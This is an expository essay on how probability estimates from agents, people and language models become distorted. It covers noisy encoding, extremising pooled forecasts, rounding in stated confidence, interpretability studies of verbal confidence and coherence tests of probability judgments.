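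An imperfect estimate r of a probability p cannot be both calibrated and free of conditional bias. If r has no conditional bias, the average of r × p equals the average of p², and if r is calibrated, it equals the average of r². When both hold, the average of (r − p)² is zero, so every estimate is exactly right. Conditional bias in a language model's stated probabilities is therefore not enough to show a mistake, since even calibrated estimates have it unless they are perfect.

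A perfect reasoner can look biased when events are grouped by something it could not know. *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* (Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget, 2014) simulated an ideal observer who judged which way a field of dots was moving, without knowing how hard each trial was. Its confidence was perfectly calibrated across all trials, but it appeared overconfident on the hard trials and underconfident on the easy ones. In trials with no overall motion, for example, it could be right only half the time, but random fluctuations still made it more than 50% confident in its answer. Likewise, the agent with the pumps cannot know that a particular type has a 2% chance, so it cannot make its reports for those types average 2% without making other reports worse.

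### When inversion works

A second agent knows each pump's true chance, p, but always reports (10p + 1)/12 instead. Its average curve is the same as the first agent's. But when it reports 10%, the true chance is always 2%, so inversion recovers it exactly.

The two agents differ in how much their reports scatter. For pump types with a true chance of 50%, the first agent's reports have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, while the second agent always reports 50%. An analyst needs many events with the same true chance to see this difference. Asking the first agent about the same pump type again would not reveal the scatter, because the agent would consult the same sample of 10.

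The right correction also depends on which events the analyst asks about. Suppose most pump types are reliable, and their true failure chances follow a Beta(1,9) distribution. The average chance is then 10%, six in ten types have a chance below 10%, and only about one in 500 has a chance above 50%. This prior works like one earlier failure and nine earlier successes, so after x failures in ten trials the best estimate is (x + 1)/20, which is 0.6 times the agent's report. A report of 16.7% should become 10%, and a report of 91.7%, after ten failures in ten trials, should become only 55%.

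The agent and its noise are the same as before. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each estimate, in percentage points, for four mixtures of events.

| True chances | Best estimate | Error of report | Error after inversion | Error of best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly, Beta(1,1) | (x + 1)/12 | 11.8 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Mostly small, Beta(1,9) | (x + 1)/20 | 10.2 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
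| Mostly middling, Beta(5,5) | (x + 5)/20 | 12.8 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Mostly near 0 or 1, Beta(0.1,0.1) | (x + 0.1)/10.2 | 9.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

Inversion helps when the events are more extreme than the agent expects. It is almost ideal in the last row, where nearly every pump type either hardly ever fails or nearly always does. When most of the chances are small, it helps a little, but far less than multiplying by 0.6. When most are middling, the agent's prior is too weak, so its reports need to move closer to 50%, but inversion moves them further away.

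Even the best estimate has some conditional bias. When most of the pumps have small chances, the corrected reports for pumps with a 2% chance average 6%, because 2% is low even for that group. An engineer who wants those reports to average 2% would have to accept larger errors on the other pumps.

Drugowitsch and colleagues found real miscalibration when their simulated observer assumed the wrong mixture of easy and hard trials. A correction that fixes such a mismatch on one set of questions can create a mismatch on another. This can happen even with an agent that, unlike people, never adapts to the probabilities it has recently seen.

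An analyst rarely knows the prior, the noise and the mixture of events. Platt scaling does not require knowing them separately. It fits a straight line in log-odds from stated probabilities to observed outcomes, which estimates how often events happen given what the agent reported. Users of the reports need this estimate, and inverting a curve fitted from known chances to reports does not provide it. But the Platt scaling line depends on the mixture of events in the training data, so it too may fail when that mixture changes.

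### Noise added when reporting

In the pump example, the noise comes from the sample, and the agent allows for it when forming an estimate. Noise can also enter later, as when someone settles on a belief and then clicks slightly to one side of the intended point on a scale. The agent has not corrected for noise added after its inference, so the analyst can improve on the report.

Suppose an agent's beliefs about many questions are calibrated. On the log-odds scale they follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each report adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. The variance of the reports is then 1 + 0.25, of which the beliefs contribute 80%, so the best guess at the belief behind a report is

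belief log-odds = 0.8 × report log-odds

Middling beliefs are more common than extreme ones, so a report of 0.90 is more likely to come from a lower belief that the noise raised than from a higher one that the noise lowered. The right correction therefore shrinks the report toward 0.5 rather than extremising it. Multiplying the report's log-odds of 2.20 by 0.8 gives 1.76, or a probability of about 0.85.

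An analyst who looked only at the average report for each belief would wrongly conclude that the reports should be made more extreme. When the agent's belief is 0.90, its reports average 0.89, which looks slightly underconfident. The average is lower because noise that is symmetric in log-odds is asymmetric in probability, as with the inspector's readings. Inverting the average curve would turn a report of 0.90 into 0.91, when the evidence supports 0.85.

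Psychologists had already met this contradiction. In studies of how people revise their opinions, researchers plotted people's probabilities against the objective ones and generally found people too cautious. In studies of calibration, researchers plotted the share of correct answers against stated confidence and found overconfidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. They then reproduced both results with a model in which random error disturbs people's true judgments.

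Their result means that neither plot alone can establish a bias in judgment, because random error around sound judgments can produce both patterns. Overconfidence may still be real, so an analyst has to estimate the error first and then check whether the data depart further from calibration than that error would cause.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, pursued this argument for general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. At either end of this scale, errors can only move a rating inward. Even if the underlying judgments are perfect, people will be right more than half the time when they report 50% and less than 100% of the time when they report 100%. This rotates the calibration curve around a point near 75%.

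A model that combined this kind of error with error in what people had learned reproduced the calibration curve from almost 40,000 responses, typically to within 3 percentage points. Juslin and colleagues concluded that the data on such questions gave very little support for a bias in how people process information. Their argument is convincing for those data, though a good fit can't rule out a small bias absorbed by the error terms.

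A calibration curve alone cannot separate early noise from late noise. *Brunswikian and Thurstonian Origins of Bias in Probability Assessment* (Juslin, Olsson and Björkman, 1997) compared a model in which people learn probabilities from limited samples with one in which they make errors when they report them. Both models predicted a moderate tendency toward overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones, which also appeared in the paper's data from 25 tasks. Only the reporting-error model predicted that the response format would matter, with more overconfidence on a scale from 0 to 100% than on one from 50% to 100%. The paper illustrated this difference with data and proposed a model with both kinds of error.

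If an agent answers the same question repeatedly while its evidence and belief stay the same, its answers vary only because of late noise. The analyst can estimate that noise from the variation and reduce it by averaging. In the example, if four reports of one belief have average log-odds of 2.20, the noise variance falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, and the best guess at the belief rises from 0.85 to 0.89. With more reports at the same average, the best guess approaches 0.90 but never passes it. Repetition therefore reduces the need for shrinking but gives no reason to extremise.

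### Averaging independent evidence

Suppose four agents each inspect a different sample of 10 pumps of the same type, and each finds one failure. All four report 2/12, or 0.167, so their average is also 0.167. But together they have seen 4 failures in 40 pumps, so an agent with all the evidence and the same uniform prior would report 5/42, or 0.119.

The average is too high because it includes the prior four times. Each agent added an imaginary failure and an imaginary success, so the average amounts to 8 failures in 48 pumps. The pooled estimate should include the prior only once. Inverting each report before averaging removes all four copies and gives 0.10, which is too low. The error from inverting shrinks as agents join. With 100 agents who each see one failure in ten, the pooled estimate is 0.101, and inverting still gives 0.10.

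Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, give the general formula for this kind of evidence. If k agents each see n separate samples, p₀ is the chance they all start from, and the prior is worth m samples, the pooled estimate is

p₀ + [k(m + n) / (m + kn)] × (average report − p₀)

For the pumps, k = 4, m = 2, n = 10 and p₀ = 0.5. The factor in square brackets is 48/42, or 1.14, so the right correction moves the average 14% further from 0.5.

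With another prior, the correction can move an estimate toward 0.5. Suppose the four agents all know that most pumps are reliable and use the Beta(1,9) prior, whose average is 10%. If each sees two failures in ten, each reports 3/20, or 15%. Pooling their samples gives 9/50, or 18%, because each sample's failure rate of 20% is above the base rate and more such evidence moves the estimate further above it. A formula that always extremises away from 0.5 would lower the 15%. Lichtendahl and colleagues therefore define extremising as moving away from the base rate, and criticise earlier methods that assume a base rate of one half or omit the base rate.

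This argument depends on the agents having different evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with a fair coin and a coin with two heads. If someone picks one at random, flips it and gets heads, the chance that it has two heads is 2/3. If two forecasters saw that same flip, the combined estimate is still 2/3. If they saw separate flips of the chosen coin that both landed heads, it is 4/5. Both forecasters report 2/3 in either case, so no formula that uses only their reports can give the right answer in both cases.

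Partial overlap in the agents' evidence can even reverse the correction. Suppose two agents with a uniform prior each see two pumps. One sees two failures and reports a failure probability of 0.75, while the other sees one failure and one success and reports 0.50. Their average is 0.625. If they saw four different pumps, three failed, and the pooled estimate is 4/6, or 0.667. But if both saw the same failed pump, there were only three pumps and two failures, so the pooled estimate is 3/5, or 0.60, and the average should move toward the base rate. Lichtendahl and colleagues use a version of this case to show that shared information reduces the need to extremise, and note that forecasting models often pick up similar features from their training data.

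Satopää and colleagues also model how the correction changes with the overlap in forecasters' information. They assume that many small pieces of information decide whether an event happens, and that each forecaster sees some of them. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and four forecasters each see 10% of the information and all say 60%. The combined estimate is 60% if all four saw the same pieces, 66% if each pair shared half of what they saw, and 89% if nobody shared anything. The size of the correction thus depends mainly on the overlap, which the analyst can seldom observe.

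In the model, overlap concerns the information that forecasters actually use, so two forecasters who read the same article may overlap only partly if they base their estimates on different parts of it. When a language model answers the same question four times, the overlap depends on why the runs differ. If they differ only in token sampling, all four answers reflect the same belief, and extremising their average would create unjustified confidence. If a reasoning model recalls different relevant facts in separate runs, the evidence differs in part, and some extremising might help. Disagreement between the runs does not show which case applies, because random sampling alone would also produce it.

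*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two causes of an average forecast that is too close to 0.5. First, the probability scale is compressed at its ends, so random errors pull the average inward. This is why reports of a 0.90 belief averaged 0.89, and it justifies a small extremising correction even when one agent has answered many times. It does not affect the median or, arguably, the average log-odds. Second, each forecaster allows for their own ignorance but not for the evidence that the others hold. This affects the mean, the median and the average log-odds. Comparing the corrections needed for the mean and the median can therefore help to separate the two causes.

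The case against plain averaging is strong in theory. Satopää and Ungar (2015) show in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best combination, even if every forecaster uses their own information properly. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* extends a similar conclusion to large groups of forecasts with added random error, under some mild conditions. The four pump agents illustrate the problem, since they all report 0.167 and any average of their reports is also 0.167, which is not the right answer.

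The gains in practice can be modest. Satopää and colleagues tested their method on 44 "superforecasters", people who had ranked in the top 1% of a forecasting tournament the year before. Their forecasts covered 123 world events, of which 23 happened. Averaging the probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.132, averaging the log-odds gave 0.128, and a method that estimated how much the forecasters' information overlapped and extremised accordingly gave 0.123. The set of events was small, and the researchers presented the result as an illustration. They also report that teams of superforecasters often need very little extremising. Members of these teams know a lot and work together, so each forecast already reflects most of what the group knows.

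*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, objects that extremising adds another parameter for the analyst to choose. This is a risk when the extremising factor comes from a few past questions, because the best value depends on how much evidence those particular forecasters shared. Applying the same factor to repeated answers from one language model would assume that the answers draw on diverse evidence, which may not be true.

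Forecasts from the same language model can also improve for different reasons. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained with different scoring rules as rewards, pooling five runs for each forecast. It divides each change in Brier score into contributions from bias, information and noise. When models were trained on the Brier score, better information contributed most to the improvement and lower noise contributed very little. Training on a logarithmic score gave the least noisy forecasts. A correction fitted to one of these models could therefore be wrong for another, even if their overall scores were similar.

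The table lists the correction for each source of error.

| Where the noise enters | What the reports look like | Right correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere; the agent applies a fixed distortion | Events with the same chance always get the same report | Invert the curve |
| Before the estimate, and the prior fits the events | Biased at each true chance, but calibrated | None |
| Before the estimate, and the prior does not fit | Miscalibrated | Adjust for the actual mixture of events |
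| When the agent reports | More spread out than the beliefs | Shrink toward the typical belief |
| When one agent reports the same belief many times | Scattered around one belief | Average the log-odds, then shrink slightly |
| Before the estimate, in several agents with different evidence | Each report calibrated, but the average too close to the base rate | Extremise away from the base rate, less if evidence overlaps |

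## What could count as noise in a language model

Noisy encoding can explain a distortion only if an agent's internal signal varies while the true probability stays the same. This may not happen in a language model. Its weights do not change after training, so the same prompt gives the same next-token probabilities every time, apart from tiny numerical differences.

A number in the prompt is also exact. The inspector who read that 2% of pumps fail had to recall the figure an hour later, but a model with "2%" in its prompt can access those tokens at every step of its answer.

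### Compressed scales without noise

Models may still represent numbers on a compressed internal scale, as people seem to. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, took 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and measured how far apart their internal activations were within each of two small models. In the best-fitting layers of one model, Llama-3-8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%.

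This is evidence about the function F in m = F(p) + ε, but not about the noise ε. Without noise, a curved F still gives every number its own signal, so no information is lost. Cacioli also averaged the activations over five sentences containing each number, which removes some of the variation that might count as noise.

The link to behaviour was also weak. Llama needed a difference of about 20% to tell apart quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", which is in the human range, but the other model, Mistral, had no such threshold. Shifting Llama's activations along the number scale had a specific effect on its comparisons when done in early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest, but little specific effect in later layers, where the pattern was strongest.

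In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) deliberately added noise. Nine models estimated quantities such as the position of a marker on a line, from text or images. Llama-4 Maverick's estimates of the ratio between two lines moved toward the middle of the range, as people's do. A fixed tendency to answer near the middle would produce the same pattern, so the researchers also blurred the images, which should make a Bayesian observer rely more on its prior.

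More accurate models generally showed stronger signs of Bayesian behaviour, and the signs were consistently stronger for images than for text. One would expect this difference if images leave a model uncertain about a quantity and text mostly does not. A theory based on noisy perception can therefore explain less when the prompt states the probability in text.

Other things can still make a stated probability vary or be inaccurate. The table lists the main candidates and whether each enters before the model forms its estimate (early) or when the model reports that estimate (late).

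| Source | Where it enters | Does repeating the same prompt reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of the digits | Late | Yes |
| Rounding | Late | No |
| Wording and format | Early or late | No, the wording has to change |
| Differences between reasoning traces | Mostly early | Yes |
| Limited evidence about the event | Early | No |

### Random digits and round numbers

Token sampling is the simplest case of noise. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of digits is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so this noise disappears.

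*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* proposes weighting each digit by its token probability. This also removes most of the sampling noise, but it is an approximation because standard access to a model gives the second digit's probabilities only for the first digit the model wrote. If a model is equally likely to write 89 or 90, the true average is 89.5, but the method gives 94 when the model writes 89 and 85 when it writes 90.

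The method still helped. On a dataset of film-review sentences, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, and it stated 95% more than half the time. Weighting the digits produced 630 different values. Reaching 98% accuracy required discarding the least confident 39.7% of answers when they were ranked by the stated values, but only 28.1% when they were ranked by the weighted ones.

However, calibration hardly changed, with expected calibration error across four datasets falling from 0.235 to 0.234. The digit probabilities helped rank answers by how likely they were to be right, but randomness in the digits was not the main reason the numbers were wrong.

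The eight values suggest a different problem, which is that models reuse a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six newer models for confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common answer was 95, and it was right 85% of the time when it gave that answer.

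When Dai and Wang asked for confidence on an unusual scale, from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of answers were still multiples of five. Multiples of five also made up 88% of GPT-5.2's answers on one dataset at temperature 1, so the pattern does not result from always taking the most likely token. Compared with the usual scale, a scale from 0 to 20 lowered calibration error in all six models, for example from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini, and the confidence values separated right from wrong answers better.

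Rounding does not fit any model with normally distributed noise. Suppose a language model rounds its probabilities to the nearest 5% but never reports less than 5%. It would then report internal estimates of 2% and 6% as 5% every time, so neither averaging repeated answers nor applying a formula could distinguish them. Inverting a weighting curve with a slope of 0.6 would turn both reports into 0.7%.

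This kind of rounding can also look like an inverse S. If the model never answers above 95% either, it overstates very small probabilities and understates very large ones, even if its internal estimates are perfect. Gemini often answers 100, which has the opposite effect at the top of the scale.

Averaging sampled answers can recover some of the information lost to rounding. If a model puts 60% of its token probability on "0%" and 40% on "5%", the average is 2%, even though the model never writes that number. This average may not match an internal estimate, but the better ranking from weighted digits suggests that the token probabilities hold information missing from the written number.

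### Is there an estimate before the number?

Distinguishing early from late noise assumes that a model forms an estimate and then reports it, but it might instead produce the number in a single step. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested which of these happens, mainly on Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%).

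Their experiments focused on the line break right after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at that point cannot depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If those activations affect the rating, the model must have begun to evaluate its answer before the request. Alternatively, the model might work out its confidence only at the final colon of the prompt, just before it writes the rating.

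In the steering experiment, the researchers calculated the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence trials. Adding this difference at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon also worked, but in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

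The researchers used patching to test whether the line break carries enough information to restore a rating. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, which dropped the ratings to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at the line break alone, in one layer. At layer 25 this recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the activations at the next token recovered none.

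The noising experiment left the answer intact and replaced the activations at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the ratings, so the model normally uses what is stored there. The same change at the next token had no effect.

The line break stores information about confidence itself, not just the content of the answer, from which the model could later judge its confidence. When the researchers swapped activations between different questions, those from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Swaps between trials with similar confidence produced smaller shifts.

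They also traced how confidence reaches the output, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its access to an irrelevant token. Blocking its access to the line break changed 21%. Blocking the line break's access to the answer had a similar effect, but in earlier layers. This supports the idea that the model first stores confidence based on the answer, then uses it to write the rating.

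The stored signal contains more than the token probabilities of the answer. Six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and minimum, explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the activations at the line break explained another 38%.

The evidence for a separate storage step is strong, because several kinds of intervention gave consistent results and the neighbouring token showed no effect. There are probably other routes too, since restoring or removing the stored signal had only partial effects. The main findings also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and, with one exception, for Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing.

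These results make it reasonable to look for two kinds of error, one in the stored signal and one in converting that signal into a number. But they do not show that the signal has the noise ε in Tong and colleagues' theory, or that the model combines the signal with a prior. The researchers introduced the disturbances themselves and did not measure how much the signal varies when the evidence stays the same.

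The experiments also concern confidence in an answer the model has already given. When an engineer asks for the chance that a pump will fail, the probability is the answer, so the model may have nothing to store beforehand. It could still estimate the chance while processing the description of the pump, but nobody can infer from the trivia questions that it does.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) place the main fault in the second step. They asked a small Qwen model each question 50 times and found a pattern in its activations that had a correlation of 0.80 with how often it was right. The pattern that predicted its stated confidence was nearly unrelated to the first. They concluded that the model has good information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating a number.

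If the stated number were unrelated to the better estimate, running a curve backwards from the first could not recover the second. The geometry does not establish that they are unrelated, because two patterns can point in different directions and still rise and fall together across questions if the activations they use are correlated. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, Gemma's ratings distinguished right from wrong answers to a useful degree, with a given right answer rated higher than a given wrong one about 71% of the time, where chance is 50%.

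### Wording and format

Wording changes a model's answer in a repeatable way, so it counts as noise only when an analyst treats one phrasing as a random choice among many. The effect can be large. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma rate the same answers with the confidence instructions placed either before the question or after the answer. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.63, and random sampling didn't cause the difference, because the model always wrote its most likely token.

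The spelling of an answer can affect a model's stated confidence more than whether the answer is correct. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang gave answers to five open models and asked for the probability that each was correct. Using the dataset's main spelling of a correct answer instead of an accepted alternative raised stated confidence by 11.4 percentage points on average. Replacing another model's plausible wrong answer with the correct one raised it by 5.6 points. The models usually used the main spelling themselves, so familiarity may explain part of the gap.

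Token probabilities are at least as sensitive. Kim and Kang took answers that the models had already given and measured the token probability of each after different prompts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. This change of prompt shifted the difference in calibration error between stated confidence and token probability by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the difference's average size after the bare question, 0.304. Most of the shift came from the instructions in the prompt, and little from where the answer began.

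A recalibration formula fitted to token probabilities with one prompt did not work with the other. The same could happen with the slope g and shift c of a weighting curve, so an analyst should fit them with the exact prompt that will be used in practice. Larger models may be less sensitive to the prompt, since their stated confidence was more stable across prompts in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026).

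Wording can change the model's evaluation or how the model turns that evaluation into a number. Kumaran and colleagues kept the wording fixed within each format, so they could not tell which happens. Researchers could use their method to find out, for instance by checking whether an instruction to sound uncertain changes the signal at the line break.

Some sensitivity to wording is reasonable. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a situation, asked how likely a conclusion was, and asked again after adding a sentence that should raise or lower the probability. In 13 of 15 model configurations, the probability moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less when "Someone said that" introduced the new sentence than when the prompt presented it as something learned. Hearsay is weaker evidence, so a smaller change makes sense. But in several configurations, the probability also moved in the wrong direction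 more often with hearsay, which caution alone would not explain.

### Several estimates in one answer

Asking a model for several estimates at once and averaging them might reduce noise. Jhang also tried this, asking for five estimates with a weight for each. The share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale fell in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In most configurations, the probabilities also moved less in response to new evidence. The dataset records only the direction in which a probability should move, so it cannot be used to check whether the less extreme answers were more accurate.

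The five estimates are not independent, because the model generates each one from a context that includes the earlier ones. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gives an example from GPT-6.1 Sol. The model answered 2% when asked how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The list looks more like a spread around one estimate than five separate attempts.

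Another experiment used problems with calculable answers to separate the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them in the average. On problems about updating a probability, asking for weights increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for five unweighted estimates. When answers included weights, using or ignoring them changed the error by only 0.05 points. The request therefore changed the estimates themselves instead of averaging away their noise.

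The effect also depends on the model. In one test, models were told that an outcome had happened and then asked for its probability, which should be 100%. Asking for five estimates instead of one moved gpt-oss-120b's answers 10.7 points further from 100%, but moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's about 4.2 points closer. Averaging pulls answers away from 0% and 100%, but Sonnet's result shows that other effects of the format can outweigh this.

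Changing the scale also gives mixed results. Dai and Wang's 0 to 20 scale improved confidence in answers, but in Jhang's probability problems smaller scales increased the error, even though they made models less likely to repeat a number from the prompt.

### Reasoning and missing evidence

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, random sampling affects the reasoning as well as the final digits. In one run the model might write that a type of pump has a weak seal, and in another that it has a good service record. The variation in the estimate therefore arises mostly early, before the model writes any number.

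The results for Magistral fit this description. Kumaran and colleagues found that information about the model's eventual confidence rating built up over the written reasoning and peaked at the last token before the final answer. Removing the signal at the line break had no effect, probably because the model could still get the information from the reasoning. An analyst could measure how much variation comes from each stage by sampling only the final number many times from one fixed piece of reasoning, then comparing the spread with that of complete new runs.

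Limited evidence is the closest match to the noise in the theory. A model trained on only a few reports about a type of pump is much like the agent with a sample of ten, and its estimate should combine those reports with data about pumps in general.

Noise from the training data remains at a temperature of zero, after averaging over runs and after rewording the prompt, because the data stays the same each time. Training text may also contain a systematic error, since people are more likely to write about a pump that failed than about one that worked. More text of the same kind would reduce the noise but not the systematic error.

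When the prompt states the chance of failure, the model does not have to estimate it from what it has learned. If the model still raises 2% and lowers 98% in its answer, limited evidence about the event cannot be the cause. Rounding, wording, imitation of human writing and mistakes in reasoning could still be causes, and most of them would need a different correction from the one the noisy-encoding theory suggests.

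## Stated probabilities of events with known chances

An event in a dice roll or a fully specified puzzle has one correct probability, so a researcher can compare a model's stated probability with it directly, without observing how often the event occurs. If noisy encoding affects models as it may affect people, three patterns should appear in the stated probabilities.

The bias should grow with the noise, so a model that estimates a chance from a blurred picture should overstate small chances more than one that reads a printed figure. A model that works out the exact answer should not overstate them at all.

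The bias should also depend on the earlier content of the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains fifty earlier questions whose answers are near 5%. As in the experiments on people, they could pull the model's next estimate toward 5% or, if its encoding adapts to them, push the estimate away from 5%.

The errors at 0 and 1 should show whether the distortion is an inverse S or plain shrinkage, which is a straight-line pull toward 0.5. An inverse S does not change the probabilities of impossible and certain events, whereas shrinkage distorts them most.

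| True chance | Shrinkage: 0.8p + 0.1 | Inverse S: log-odds slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 2% | 11.6% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 21.1% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 100% |

These two curves differ by at most 5 percentage points between 1% and 99%, so an experiment can distinguish them only by using events with chances very close to 0 or 1.

### Two theories behind one line

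Two theories of human judgment predict shrinkage. In the Bayesian sampler, which *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) introduced, people cannot look up their own beliefs. They imagine or remember N cases and count the x cases in which the event happens. Because N is small, they combine the count with a general-purpose prior and report

(x + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the strength of the prior. The agent that inspected ten pumps follows this rule, with N = 10 and β = 1.

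In probability theory plus noise, which Costello and Watts proposed in 2014, people also count cases, but they misread each one with probability d instead of using a prior. They therefore count some failures as successes and some successes as failures. If a share p of the cases are failures, the share they count as failures averages p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d.

Both theories lead to the same line:

average report = (1 − 2d)p + d

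In the Bayesian sampler, d equals β/(N + 2β), so people who draw more cases shrink their estimates less. With eight cases (N = 8) and β = 1, d is 0.1.

An analyst who knows d can invert the linear formula by subtracting d from the report and dividing by 1 − 2d. With d = 0.1, a report of 0.12 becomes 0.025, the engineer's 10% becomes zero, and a report of 0.05 becomes −0.0625, which is not a possible probability. In the Bayesian sampler, d is the smallest possible report, so a report of 0.05 would mean that d is at most 0.05. Likewise, GPT-6.1 Sol's answer of 2% about the truck-driving birdwatcher would mean that d is at most 0.02. In the other theory, a single report can fall below d by chance, but the average cannot.

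The theories differ on whether the report needs correcting. In the Bayesian sampler, the report is a rational estimate from eight cases. If the prior fits the events, inverting a single report raises the average error, as it did for the agent with ten pumps. In probability theory plus noise, misread cases bias the report. Counting more cases removes the random scatter but not this bias, so inverting a report based on many cases recovers p.

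An analyst can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times. If every run draws a fresh sample from the same underlying belief, the average report approaches the line under either theory, and inverting that average recovers the belief. But the runs may not draw fresh samples. For a fair coin, a Bayesian sampler that draws eight cases per answer would give answers with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. A model that answers 50% every time is not sampling this way, and repeating the question more times would not justify the correction.

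### What probability identities can detect

Future weather and political events have no known chances to compare a model's answers with, but its answers to related questions should still obey the rules of probability. A probability identity is a sum that must equal a fixed value for any two events A and B, whatever their chances. Shrinkage changes some of these sums but not others.

| Sum of stated probabilities | Correct value | Average under shrinkage |
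|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0 | d |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 2d |
| P(A) + P(not A) | 1 | 1 |

Every report includes an extra d, so the error depends on how many more terms the sum adds than it subtracts. People's answers follow this pattern closely. Their average is near zero for the balanced sum in the first row and about twice as large in the third row as in the second.

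Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all now several generations old. They used 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as rain and cold, and half were about politics and society, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. The models judged each event and combination in a separate prompt and replied only with a number. On average, the larger model in each family came closer to the correct sums.

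The researchers also submitted each prompt five times at a temperature of 1. Answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. Both theories predict this pattern, and people's answers also show it.

Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that these results cannot separate the two theories, but favour the Bayesian sampler on theoretical grounds. Under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is equivalent to Bayesian inference about the hidden process that produced the text. They concede that one of these assumptions, about the order of the data, may not hold for individual tokens. They also assume that the probability a model states is the one it infers. Even if both assumptions hold, the argument does not explain why a model's prior should be centred on 0.5, as the shrinkage requires.

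The identities are also weak evidence for shrinkage. As the researchers point out, someone who answered 0.5 to everything would produce a similar pattern. An inverse S can produce it too. Suppose A and "B and not A" each have a chance of 10%, so "A or B" has a chance of 20%. A log-odds slope of 0.6 turns these into 21.1%, 21.1% and 30.3%, so the sum in the second row of the table is 0.119. Shrinkage with d = 0.1 gives a similar sum, 0.1. The identities can show that something inflates small probabilities, but not the shape of the curve.

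### Coherence tests on newer models

Researchers have since tested newer models on several rules of probability. These models did better, but a model could satisfy some of the rules even if its stated probabilities followed a weighting curve.

Under the rules of probability, "A and B" cannot be more likely than A. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether five models follow this rule on 50 items. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. But any weighting curve that always rises keeps probabilities in the right order, so a model could state 10% for a 2% chance and still pass. The same five models failed about 30% of tests of whether their probabilities moved in the right direction as a factor in the question grew stronger. A rising curve cannot cause those failures either, so noise or faulty reasoning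 must explain them.

The rule that P(A) and P(not A) sum to 1 has a similar limitation, because shrinkage toward 0.5 and a symmetric inverse S both preserve the sum. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the stated probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B violated this rule by 0.122, and its first-token probabilities by 0.293. The violation was 0.064 for Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly.

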